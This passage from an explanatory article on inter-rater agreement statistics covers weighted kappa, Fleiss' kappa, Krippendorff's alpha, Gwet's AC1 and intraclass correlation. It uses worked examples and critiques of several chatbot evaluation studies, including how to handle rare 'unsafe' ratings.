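A factor of three is hard to defend over two or five, and readers can't compare the result with a coefficient from a study that used other weights. A team in this position would probably do better to report linear kappa for the whole scale and a separate unweighted kappa for harmful versus safe, which here is 0.57. Readers can then judge how much the boundary matters.

The team should choose the weights before collecting any ratings. Van Oest makes this a general rule and warns that researchers may abuse lenient weights to get artificially high scores. In the running example, a researcher who tried all three standard options could report either 0.52 or 0.72 without making any error in arithmetic. Readers can't interpret a weighted kappa unless the paper states which weights it used. The best protection is to publish the full table of paired scores, which has only 25 cells for a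 five-point scale and lets anyone calculate kappa with other weights.

### More than two raters

James lists weighted kappa as a coefficient for two raters only. For larger groups, the usual workaround is to calculate it for every pair of raters and average the results. Revelle's cohen.kappa function for the statistical language R reports results for every pair when there are more than two raters.

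The seven pathologists' 21 quadratic kappas range from 0.40 to 0.84 and average 0.66. But the six pairs that include the most lenient pathologist average 0.53, and the other 15 average 0.71. Someone who read only the overall average would conclude that the group was moderately consistent, when six people agreed fairly well and one applied a different standard. Anyone who averages over pairs should therefore also publish the separate values, or at least their range.

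The 21 values are also not independent. Each pathologist appears in six of them, so one careless rater lowers six coefficients.

Another problem with a simple average is that it gives a pair of raters with ten replies in common as much weight as a pair with 500. When raters rotate, most of the coefficients may be impossible to calculate. In the study of empathic replies, for example, each person rated so few replies that most pairs had none in common.

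If every rater has rated every item, one improvement is to average the observed and expected disagreement separately over all pairs of raters, then divide the observed average by the expected one. Van Oest describes an equivalent weighted kappa for three or more raters, which keeps each rater's own marginal distribution. If the raters rotate, it makes more sense to pool their ratings, as Scott's pi does for two people, because no individual's distribution has a special role.

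## How is agreement measured among three or more raters?

A table like the one for raters A and B needs another dimension for each additional rater, so with three or more people it is easier to count how many gave each item each score. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971 for nominal categories, uses only these counts. Krippendorff's alpha also starts from these counts, but it can account for the distance between scores and still works when some ratings are missing.

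### Fleiss' kappa

Suppose three people score five replies from 1 to 3:

| | Raters giving a 1 | Raters giving a 2 | Raters giving a 3 | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Reply 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Reply 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Reply 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Reply 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 of 15 | 0.733 |

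Fleiss measured agreement on an item by the share of pairs of ratings that match. If m people rate an item and n(c) of them choose category c, then

agreement on the item = sum over categories of n(c) × [n(c) − 1] ÷ [m × (m − 1)]

For reply 3 this gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ (3 × 2), or 0.33. The average over the five replies is 0.733.

Chance agreement comes from the pooled ratings. Each score accounts for 5 of the 15 ratings, so two ratings drawn at random from the pool match with a probability of 3 × (1/3)², or 0.333. Therefore

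Fleiss' kappa = (0.733 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.60

In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) used Fleiss' kappa in an evaluation of Korean-language assistants for cars. Three of their 27 raters judged each item. Nearly all the criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the assistant asked for clarification when a request was unclear. On that question the three raters were unanimous for 33 of 65 items. The other 32 must have split two against one, which leaves one matching pair out of three, so the mean agreement was (33 + 32 × 0.33) ÷ 65, or 0.67. The lowest possible mean agreement for three raters and two categories is 0.33, because at least two raters have to agree on every item. Kappa was only 0.33. On whether the assistant responded properly to harmful requests, the raters were unanimous for 27 of 31 items, the mean agreement was 0.91 and kappa was 0.82.

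These kappas reflect revised instructions. Jeong and colleagues first collected 1,908 ratings and found that ambiguous definitions explained much of the disagreement, so they discarded 696 ratings and collected another 1,200 under clearer guidelines. They say they removed every sample that the ambiguous definitions affected. This is much easier to defend than removing only the items on which people disagreed, which would have inflated the kappas. Anyone who reuses the criteria can expect similar agreement only with the clearer guidelines.

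### Which kappa it extends

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, since it pools all raters' ratings to calculate chance agreement. With two raters, it equals pi. Artstein and Poesio attribute the name to historical accident and call the coefficient multi-pi. Computational linguists also adopted this coefficient in the 1990s under the name "kappa", so the confusion appears in decades of papers. Even *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* lists it among the extensions of Cohen's kappa.

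Conger (1980) and Davies and Fleiss (1982) extended Cohen's kappa to three or more raters, according to *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022). Their versions keep a separate marginal distribution for each rater, so they require knowing who gave which score. Suppose the same three people rated all five replies above, and one of them gave the lone 2s to replies 3 and 4. The extended Cohen's kappa is then 0.62, compared with 0.60 for Fleiss' kappa. Calculating Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters instead gives 1.00, 0.44 and 0.44, which average 0.63. If a paper reports "kappa" for three raters, the term could refer to any of these measures.

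The averages differ only slightly here, but the three separate kappas also show that two people agreed on everything and the third disagreed with them. Fleiss' kappa doesn't show this, because it would still be 0.60 if the lone 2s for replies 3 and 4 had come from two different people.

An advantage of ignoring the raters' identities is that different people can rate different items, as in *LoCar*, because the calculation needs only the counts. But Fleiss' formula requires the same number of ratings for every item. For example, it works if every reply has three ratings, whether they come from a pool of three people or 300, but not if some replies have four.

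Fleiss' kappa also treats all mismatches as equal. Suppose the dissenting ratings in the table had been two points away from the majority instead of one, so that the counts for replies 3 and 4 were (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The disagreement would be much more serious, because some raters would think a reply helpful and others would think it unhelpful, but the mean agreement would still be 0.733. Kappa would fall only from 0.60 to 0.58, and only because chance agreement rises from 0.333 to 0.36 when the raters use the middle score less often.

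The Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 in *ESC-Skills* is hard to interpret because the raters used a scale from 1 to 5, and kappa would be about the same whether their scores differed by one point or by several. If most disagreements were by one point, the raters agreed considerably more closely than 0.54 suggests. If many were by two or three points, small differences between average scores deserve much less trust.

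### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed alpha for content analysis around 1970. Like the other coefficients, alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) sets out the calculation step by step. The researcher has to choose a distance between scores, which sets how serious each mismatch is. The observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same reply. The expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, whichever replies they belong to. Alpha is 0 when these two averages are equal, which means that two people's ratings of the same reply are, on average, no closer to each other than ratings of different replies.

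For nominal categories, the distance is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. In the original table of five replies, 4 of the 15 pairs of ratings for the same reply don't match, so the observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 15, or 0.267. The 15 ratings form 105 pairs regardless of reply, and 75 of these don't match, so the expected disagreement is 75 ÷ 105, or 0.714. Alpha is 1 − 0.267 ÷ 0.714, or 0.63.

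Fleiss' kappa was 0.60 for the same ratings. The difference comes from a correction for small samples. Fleiss' formula draws two ratings from the pool as if the first went back before the second draw, so a 1 meets another 1 with a probability of 5/15. Krippendorff's formula never pairs a rating with itself. Once we have drawn a 1, only four of the remaining 14 ratings are 1s, and the probability is 4/14. With n ratings in total, the two coefficients differ by

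nominal alpha − Fleiss' kappa = (1 − Fleiss' kappa) ÷ n

With 15 ratings, the difference between Fleiss' kappa and alpha is 0.03, and with several hundred it is negligible. It is less than 0.01 for each of *LoCar*'s yes-or-no criteria. Jeong and colleagues switched to alpha for their only ordinal criterion, a three-point rating of how concise each reply was, and got 0.27. They could just as well have used alpha for everything, which would have given readers one coefficient to interpret instead of two. Yes-or-no ratings can mismatch in only one way, so the choice of distance makes no difference for them.

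### Distances for ordered scores

For scores i and j on an interval scale,

interval distance = (i − j)²

Alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, as quadratically weighted kappa does. In the five-reply example, 50 of the 105 possible pairs are one point apart and 25 are two points apart, so the expected disagreement is (50 × 1 + 25 × 4) ÷ 105, or 1.43. The observed disagreement is still 0.267, because every mismatch within a reply is a single point, and alpha rises to 0.81.

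Moving the two odd ratings further from the majority now has a large effect:

| | Odd ratings one point away | Odd ratings two points away |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for reply 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Counts for reply 4 | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Interval alpha | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Interval alpha assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large. Krippendorff's ordinal distance avoids this assumption by using the number of ratings that separate two scores:

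ordinal distance = (half the ratings of i + all ratings between i and j + half the ratings of j)²

The formula for ordinal distance gives the squared difference between two scores' average places when all the scores are lined up from lowest to highest. In the running example, A and B gave 200 scores. The 45 ones occupy places 1 to 45, so their average place is 23. The 70 twos have an average place of 80.5, and the 85 threes have an average place of 158. The ordinal distance is therefore 57.5² between a 1 and a 2, 77.5² between a 2 and a 3, and 135² between a 1 and a 3. Ordinal alpha is interval alpha calculated on these average places instead of on the scores themselves.

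A and B's ratings then give three values of alpha:

| Distance | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.523 |
| Ordinal | 1,606 | 5,822 | 0.724 |
| Interval | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0.723 |

The ordinal disagreements are large numbers because each distance is a squared difference in position in a line of 200, but alpha depends only on the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Nominal alpha is close to Scott's pi (0.520), and interval alpha is close to quadratic kappa (0.721). Hayes and Krippendorff state that, for two raters, interval alpha is the same as Karl Pearson's original intraclass correlation of 1901.

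Krippendorff also defines distances for ratio scales, for circular ones such as the time of day, and for scales between two opposite poles. Researchers seldom need these for chatbot ratings. Whether to square the distances is a more practical question. All of his formulas for ordered scores square them, which makes large mismatches count heavily, as quadratic weights do. With unsquared distances, interval alpha for A and B would be 0.62, the same as their linear kappa. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* accepts distance functions written by users, so researchers who prefer linear weights can use them.

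Interval alpha squares the differences between ratings, so a single item can lower it considerably. In Krippendorff's own example, four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with some ratings missing, and interval alpha is 0.849. One item, rated 1, 2, 3 and 4, accounts for about three-quarters of the observed disagreement, and without it alpha would be 0.96. Before concluding that raters are unreliable, a team should look for items like this, since the disagreement may have an obvious cause, such as half the raters misreading a reply.

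Hayes and Krippendorff argue that alpha's common form makes values comparable across types of scale, so an alpha for error types should mean the same thing as one for helpfulness scores. This seems too strong, since A and B's scores have an alpha of 0.52 or 0.72 depending on the distance. More usefully, they observe that alpha is higher than its nominal version when the mismatches follow the order of the scale. A large gap between the two means that most mismatches are near misses. But readers can make this comparison only if a paper states which distance it used, and many tools make it easy to pick the wrong one. In the program that Hayes and Krippendorff wrote for the statistical packages SPSS and SAS, the user selects the distance by typing a number from 1 to 4, so a mistyped digit would have changed the alpha for their election articles from 0.76 to 0.48.

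### Alpha with two raters

Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even for two raters and nominal categories with no ratings missing, because alpha pools the two raters' scores and Cohen's kappa doesn't. James mistakenly states that they are mathematically equivalent in this case. Both happen to be 0.523 in the running example, so the mistake is easy to make. Hayes and Krippendorff say that two-rater nominal alpha approaches Scott's pi as the number of ratings grows.

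An example from Krippendorff shows the difference. Two people, Meg and Owen, rate ten items as 0 or 1. They agree on six items, and Meg gives two 1s while Owen gives four. The first column below shows the coefficients for their ratings, and the second shows what they would be for 100 items in the same proportions.

| | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Scott's pi | 0.048 | 0.048 |
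| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.095 | 0.052 |

With ten items, the small-sample correction happens to bring alpha close to kappa. With 100 items, the correction almost disappears, and alpha is close to pi.

Treating Cohen's kappa and alpha as equivalent matters most when two raters have different habits. For Di Eugenio and Glass's invented pair of biased raters, Cohen's kappa is 0.36 and alpha is 0.29. Someone who expected the two to match might suspect a software bug. Krippendorff's own texts are a safer source for definitions, and his 12-item example is a convenient test for any program that calculates alpha. The correct values are 0.743 for nominal, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval distances.

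### Ordinal or interval distance?

Ordinal alpha depends only on the order of the scores. If "helpful" is scored 5 instead of 3 in the running example, interval alpha falls from 0.723 to 0.706, while ordinal alpha stays at 0.724. This is a good reason to prefer ordinal alpha when nobody can say whether the step from "unhelpful" to "partly helpful" is as large as the step from "partly helpful" to "helpful".

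However, ordinal distances depend on how often raters used each score, which is unrelated to how serious a mismatch is. In Krippendorff's 12-item example, the pool contains nine 1s and thirteen 2s but only five 4s and three 5s, so a mismatch between a 1 and a 2 has a distance of 121, compared with 16 for a mismatch between a 4 and a 5.

The choice between ordinal and interval distances often makes little difference. The election articles have an ordinal alpha of 0.760 and an interval alpha of 0.757, and the two values are even closer in the running example. On a three-point scale, the two alphas are identical if the raters use the lowest and highest scores equally often. But chatbot ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale, and then the two distances can lead to opposite conclusions.

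Suppose two people score 100 replies from 1 to 5, and their 200 ratings consist of four 1s, six 2s, twenty 3s, eighty 4s and ninety 5s. Here are two ways in which they might disagree:

| | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 replies get a 4 from one rater and a 5 from the other | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 4 replies get a 1 from one rater and a 3 from the other | 0.94 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

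(In each case they agree on all the other replies.)

In the first row, the raters reliably separate poor replies from good ones but can't reliably tell a 4 from a 5. Ordinal alpha is low because the boundary between 4 and 5 falls near the middle of the ranked ratings, so confusing these two scores disrupts most of the ranking. If the study aims to rank replies that are nearly all good, 0.49 reflects the raters' agreement fairly and 0.75 overstates it. If the aim is to find the poor replies, 0.75 is the fairer figure and 0.49 is too low.

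The second row is more worrying, because whenever one rater gave a reply a 1, the lowest score, the other gave it an average 3. Ordinal alpha is still almost perfect, because only a few ratings lie between a 1 and a 3. Interval alpha is somewhat lower at 0.90, but that is also too high to reveal the problem. Ordinal alpha would be a particularly poor choice for safety ratings, where the lowest score is usually the one that matters, and a team should check agreement on that score separately.

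Ordinal alphas are also hard to compare because the distances between ratings change. If a new version of a chatbot produces better replies, the ratings move up the scale and the same mismatch between a 4 and a 5 gets a different weight. Interval distances stay fixed, although the expected disagreement still changes with the mix of replies.

Interval alpha is probably the better default for 1-to-5 scores that researchers will average, for the same reason that quadratic kappa is. Ordinal alpha suits verbal categories whose spacing can't be justified, and studies that use the scores only to rank replies. Researchers can calculate both from the same ratings. If the two differ by more than a few hundredths, disagreement is usually concentrated in one part of the scale, and researchers should report which part.

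### Missing ratings

Some ratings are nearly always missing, because raters run out of time or because the study never asked everyone to rate everything. Krippendorff's alpha excludes any item with only one rating, since there is nothing to compare that rating with, and also leaves the rating out of the pool used to calculate expected disagreement. It keeps all other ratings. In the 12-item example, seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing and one item has a single rating, so alpha uses 40 of the 41 existing ratings.

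When items have different numbers of ratings, alpha weights each item's average distance by its number of ratings. A reply with four ratings therefore has twice the influence of a reply with two, even though it has six pairs of ratings rather than one. In the five-reply example, reply 3 was rated 1, 1 and 2. If one of the people who gave it a 1 had skipped it, its weight would drop from three to two, and interval alpha would be 0.79 instead of 0.81.

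Five people produced 159 of the 200 possible ratings of the election articles, but only two of the 40 articles had a rating from all five. Most had four ratings. Fleiss' formula would have required discarding the other 38 articles or removing ratings until every remaining article had the same number, whereas alpha used all 159 ratings.

The same property makes alpha suitable for studies that rotate raters, such as the one on empathic replies, where most pairs of raters had no reply in common. But alpha doesn't show whether a mismatch comes from a harsh rater or a difficult reply, because both add to the observed disagreement.

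Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026), in *CONVODRIFT*, could have made more use of this property. They built a dataset of artificial conversations in which a user keeps asking for changes to a piece of writing, often to make it more casual or more formal. Three people scored a sample of 850 conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including fluency and coherence. To cover as many conversations as possible, the researchers gave only some of them to more than one person:

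| Raters per conversation | Conversations | Ratings per criterion | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 525 | 525 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 1 | 375 | 375 | 0 |

This is a sensible design, but the researchers calculated alpha only on the 175 conversations that all three people had rated. Alpha can also be calculated with the 300 that had two ratings. Including them would have raised the number of conversations to 475 and the number of pairs of ratings from 525 to 825, without collecting any new ratings. Each pair of raters shared 100 of the 300, so the larger set would have been just as balanced. A separate alpha for the 300 would also have helped check whether agreement on the fully shared conversations was typical.

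Kotalawala and colleagues report ordinal alphas from 0.76 to 0.96, averaging 0.88, for seven criteria rated from 1 to 5. The two lowest, 0.763 and 0.777, are for how accurately the dataset labels requests for a change of tone and the direction of the change. The raters also corrected these labels, and the alphas for their corrections are 0.7628 and 0.7772. Two different kinds of rating are unlikely to produce the same pair of values by chance, so the two values in the table of criteria are probably the alphas for the corrections. The alphas for the other five criteria average 0.92.

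If so, the choice of distance is a problem for the direction labels, which the dataset codes as 0 for no change, 1 for more casual and 2 for more formal. An ordinal alpha would treat these codes as a ranking, with "more casual" in the middle. A disagreement between "more casual" and "more formal" would then count as smaller than one between "no change" and "more formal", even though casual and formal are opposites. Nominal distances would avoid this, as would putting "no change" in the middle.

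Alpha also doesn't correct for ratings that are missing because of the item itself. If raters skip the conversations they find hard to judge, the remaining ratings will agree more than a complete set would have, and the team can't detect this from the coefficient. Assigning conversations at random, as in a planned rotation, prevents this. If raters can skip items freely, the team should record who skipped what and check whether the other raters tend to disagree on the conversations that one rater skipped.

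## Why can raters agree on almost everything and still score near zero?

Kappa and alpha can be surprisingly low when nearly all ratings fall into one category, as they usually do when people check a chatbot's replies for safety. Suppose A and B label 100 new replies as safe or unsafe. Both call 94 of them safe. A flags three of the remaining six as unsafe, and B flags the other three. The first column below shows these ratings, and the other two show ratings with the same percent agreement.

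| | No shared flag | One shared flag | Balanced categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 94 | 93 | 47 |
| Only A says unsafe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only B says unsafe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both say unsafe | 0 | 1 | 47 |
| Percent agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In the first column, A and B each call 97% of the replies safe, so random pairing would produce about 94.2 matches. They matched on 94. The expected number of shared flags is only 0.09, so two people who each flagged three replies at random would have none in common about nine times out of ten. Kappa is near zero because A's and B's flags overlap no more than random flags would. Moving one reply from "both safe" to "both unsafe" raises kappa to 0.22, while percent agreement stays at 94%.

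Krippendorff's alpha equals kappa to two decimal places in all three columns. With two raters and two categories, the two measures hardly differ, although James rates kappa as highly sensitive to imbalanced categories and alpha as only moderately sensitive.

Feinstein and Cicchetti made this problem famous in 1990 as the first of two paradoxes. The second is that kappa can be higher when two raters use the categories at different rates, as with Di Eugenio and Glass's biased raters. If A had made all six unshared flags in the middle column, kappa would be 0.24 instead of 0.22. Pooling the ratings, as Scott's pi and alpha do, removes the second paradox but not the first. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), complaints about such results have grown since 2013, especially about Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

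### Coefficients designed to avoid the problem

The simplest alternative is the prevalence-adjusted kappa, where prevalence means how common a category is among the items. It sets chance agreement to 0.50 for two categories, however often the raters used each one. The coefficient is then 2 × 0.94 − 1, or 0.88, in all three columns. With two categories, it is identical to Bennett's S, a coefficient from 1954. It is also just percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information to the 0.94.

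Kilem Gwet's AC1 has become the most prominent alternative. It has the same form as kappa, but for q categories its chance agreement is

chance agreement = [1 ÷ (q − 1)] × sum over categories of share × (1 − share)

where "share" is a category's share of the two raters' pooled ratings. In the first column this is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.058, and

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.058) ÷ (1 − 0.058) = 0.94

AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* gives Gwet's reasoning. Kappa's baseline treats every rating as unrelated to the item, but raters recognize most cases and guess only on the hard ones. When someone guesses among q categories, the two ratings match by luck with probability 1/q. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the categories. The estimate is highest when they use all categories equally and zero when they put everything in one. For A and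 B, the estimate is that about 12% of the replies involved a guess, and half of those, or 5.8% of all replies, would match by luck.

Gwet also defends this estimate by arguing that raters who put every item in the same category must know what they are doing, so their agreement can't be due to chance.

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses, as weighted kappa does. Its chance agreement is

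chance agreement = [sum of all credits ÷ (q × (q − 1))] × sum over categories of share × (1 − share)

The "sum of all credits" adds up the credit for every possible pair of scores. For the helpfulness ratings in the running example, AC1 is 0.54 and unweighted kappa is 0.52. With quadratic credits, AC2 is 0.76 and weighted kappa is 0.72. The choice between kappa and AC1 or AC2 matters little there because A and B used all three scores fairly often.

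Kappa and AC1 can differ greatly when one category dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots both coefficients for pairs of equally accurate raters and finds that kappa drops noticeably once prevalence passes 60%, while AC1 stays in line with the raters' agreement. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative when all the matches are in one category, but AC1 is very close to percent agreement. Supporters of AC1 see this stability as its main advantage.

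### Is the low value a mistake?

Krippendorff rejects most of the alleged paradoxes, and others also defend the low values. In the first column, for example, a coefficient near zero is correct because the ratings are meant to find unsafe replies, and A and B never agreed on one. If the team blocked every reply that A flagged, B would object to all three decisions.

Vach and Gerke (2023) object to AC1 more directly in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that for two categories, its "chance agreement" is really the disagreement chance would produce if both raters used each category as often as each other. For A and B, kappa subtracts 0.942 and AC1 subtracts 0.058, which add up to 1. As a category gets rarer, matching by luck becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it.

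In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each call 90% of the items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because they never call the same item negative. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Likewise, A and B each flag three replies out of 100, so they must agree on at least 94, and their AC1 of 0.94 is the lowest possible at that rate.

Suppose a third rater, C, calls every reply safe without reading any. C agrees with A on 97 replies, three more than B does. Kappa for A and C is 0, which is right, since C's ratings contain no information. AC1 is 0.97, so C appears to be a better match for A than B is. Gwet assumes that people who put everything in one category know what they are doing, which is hard to accept for paid raters with a long queue.

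AC1 also fails on the two people from the first section who answered a yes-or-no question by rolling dice. They agree 72% of the time, and their AC1 is 0.62.

Gwet tested AC1 in simulations and found it less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias against a "true" agreement defined within AC1's own model, so AC1's better result isn't surprising. They still allow that AC1 might supplement kappa, or even replace it if shown to be conceptually superior. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage, but warns that its values aren't comparable with kappas.

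Defenders of AC1 do have a point about the raters themselves. Suppose two raters each recognize 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. They keep the same skill in both rows below, and only the replies change:

| | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the replies are unsafe | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 95% |
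| 3% of the replies are unsafe | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 36% |

Kappa drops from 0.72 to 0.30 even though the raters are no worse, so it is a misleading measure of their skill. But their labels do become less useful. When only 3% of the replies are unsafe, most flags are false alarms, because there are so many safe replies to flag by mistake. Kappa falls as more of the flags become false alarms, while AC1 rises, so kappa is the better guide for a team that wants to find unsafe replies.

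The score of −0.03 isn't strong evidence that A and B can't recognize an unsafe reply, because there may not have been one among the 100. Krippendorff argues that ratings that hardly vary contain little information about reliability, and he has proposed measures of how much they contain. With only six flags, it's reasonable to conclude that the study hasn't shown whether the raters are reliable.

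### Agreement on each category

Part of the quarrel comes from asking one number to answer two questions. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* notes that doctors want to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis, and kappa doesn't tell them directly. A separate figure for each category does:

agreement on a category = 2 × items that both raters put in the category ÷ (A's total for the category + B's total)

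For "safe" this is 188 ÷ 194, or 0.97, and for "unsafe" it is 0 ÷ 6, or 0. When one rater calls a reply safe, the other almost always does too, but they never agree that a reply is unsafe. Together, these figures explain the 0.94 and the −0.03. If A and B had shared one flag, as in the middle column, agreement on "unsafe" would be 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25.

Gwet recommends something similar in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002). He says that researchers can't answer every specific question with a summary coefficient, and that they can calculate agreement for one category at a time. These figures differ from the separate kappas for each score in the section on Cohen's kappa, which wouldn't help here because they all equal the overall kappa when there are only two categories.

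Agreement on a category isn't corrected for chance. The 0.97 for "safe" is no higher than unrelated ratings would give, because each rater says "safe" 97% of the time. Readers can make this comparison if the paper reports how often each rater used each category.

### A consensus percentage for unsafe sessions

Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Graph2Counsel* when they evaluated counseling sessions written by a language model. Four clinicians compared sessions in 100 sets, with two clinicians rating each set. A set contained one new session and one from each of three earlier datasets. The clinicians ranked the four sessions on criteria such as authenticity, and their agreement on these rankings gave ordinal alphas from 0.65 to 0.74. For safety, they only marked sessions in which the counselor was harmful, dismissive or judgmental. The researchers considered alpha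 unreliable for such rare events, so they instead reported the percentage of sessions on which the clinicians agreed, which was 91%.

The published rates of unsafe sessions are 3.0%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.5%. With 200 ratings per dataset, that makes 6, 2, 2 and 1 flags, or 11 in total. The 91% agreement must refer to the 100 comparisons, because 11 flags are too few to produce 9% disagreement over 400 individual sessions. The clinicians therefore disagreed on nine comparisons, each of which required at least one flag. That leaves at most two flags, so the two clinicians can have agreed on no more than one unsafe session.

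Alpha for the 400 sessions would be 0.17 if the clinicians agreed on one flag and −0.01 if they agreed on none. Mandal and colleagues were right that alpha is unstable here, since one session makes that much difference, and they were open about why they left it out. But the 91% agreement is a poor replacement, because the clinicians would have agreed on about 90% of the comparisons if they had placed their 11 flags at random. It would have been more informative to report that the clinicians made 11 flags and shared at most one.

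The same counts weaken the paper's conclusion about safety. The researchers report that their dataset has the lowest rate of unsafe sessions and attribute this to its grounding in psychological theory and real counseling. But the 0.5% rate represents one flag and the 1.0% rate represents two, and at least nine of the 11 flags came from a clinician whose colleague didn't share the concern.

### When nearly every reply is good

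Graded scores have a similar problem, which statisticians call restricted range. Reliability depends on how much the items differ as well as on how carefully people rate them. Suppose raters' scores are typically off by half a point, which is an error variance of 0.25. If the real quality of the replies has a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. If the replies are all good and their quality has a variance of only 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.25), or 0.29, even though the raters are just as accurate.

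*Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports this pattern in a study of postpartum health advice from ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3. Three clinical experts, each with more than 15 years of experience, trained together and then scored the chatbots' output from 1 to 5. The first stage used 180 replies to questions based on medical guidelines, and nearly all were good. The second stage used questions from 120 women who had recently given birth. The chatbots differed much more in this stage, with ChatGPT averaging 4.75 for correctness and DeepSeek 3.35.

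The table compares the spread of the final scores, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, with the ICC for the average of the three experts' scores:

| | Variance of final scores | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline questions: correctness | 0.06 | 0.435 |
| Guideline questions: consistency with guidelines | 0.15 | 0.591 |
| Guideline questions: safety | 0.27 | 0.406 |
| Guideline questions: completeness | 0.41 | 0.630 |
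| Guideline questions: clinical management | 0.49 | 0.726 |
| Women's questions: correctness | 0.70 | 0.895 |
| Women's questions: safety | 0.76 | 0.895 |

The researchers attribute the low values to the high scores, which left the experts to distinguish good replies from slightly better ones. That explanation fits correctness well but safety less well, because the safety scores varied more than those for consistency with guidelines but had a lower ICC. The experts probably also had different ideas of what makes advice safe, and the paper mentions differences in their sensitivity to risk.

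The high ICCs in the second stage also need careful interpretation, because the researchers calculated each one on both chatbots' output together. The ICC for completeness was 0.934, the highest in that stage. But DeepSeek's final completeness scores were all 3, while ChatGPT's averaged 4.68, so about 86% of the variance came from the difference between the chatbots. The experts could clearly tell the two chatbots apart, but this ICC doesn't show whether they could tell DeepSeek's better replies from its worse ones. An ICC for DeepSeek alone would probably be close to zero. Using the scores to choose among one chatbot's replies would require a separate ICC for that chatbot.

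The low ICCs also matter for the study's results. DeepSeek scored higher than ChatGPT for safety on the guideline questions (4.48 against 4.24), a statistically significant difference. On the women's questions, ChatGPT scored 4.90 and DeepSeek 3.35. Zhao and colleagues treat the first-stage results for correctness and safety as exploratory, which seems right. Averaging over many replies evens out random errors in the scores, but it doesn't remove a preference that the three experts have but others might not.

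Percent agreement also depends on what people compare. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts rank long answers to scientific questions, three at a time, from six AI systems. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs and checked how often two experts chose the same winner or both declared a tie:

| Systems compared | Percent agreement |
|---|---|
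| All six | 55.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| A strong, a middling and a weak one | 64.1% |
| The strongest and the weakest | 73.1% |

A researcher could therefore raise agreement by 18 percentage points, with the same experts and instructions, just by dropping the four systems in the middle. But narrowing the comparison to the best systems didn't lower agreement, perhaps because the full set already contained several systems of similar quality. Hwang and colleagues conclude that readers should interpret agreement in light of the systems a study compared. Agreement of 73% in a study of two very different chatbots may well reflect less careful rating than 55% in a study of two similar ones.

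The paper counts it as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. It states that giving half credit in these cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right, since half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%. The researchers probably gave full credit or left these pairs out. In either case, most of the disagreements were about whether one answer was better at all, rather than which one was better, as one would expect when many of the answers are about equally good.

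### Designing a study around rare cases

The best remedy is to include more items of the rare kind. University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* advises anyone who can control the mix of cases to balance them. If 3% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, a team would need to rate about 1,700 random replies to find 50 unsafe ones. It takes much less work to use prompts that are likely to produce unsafe replies, or to have software pick out suspicious replies for people to rate.

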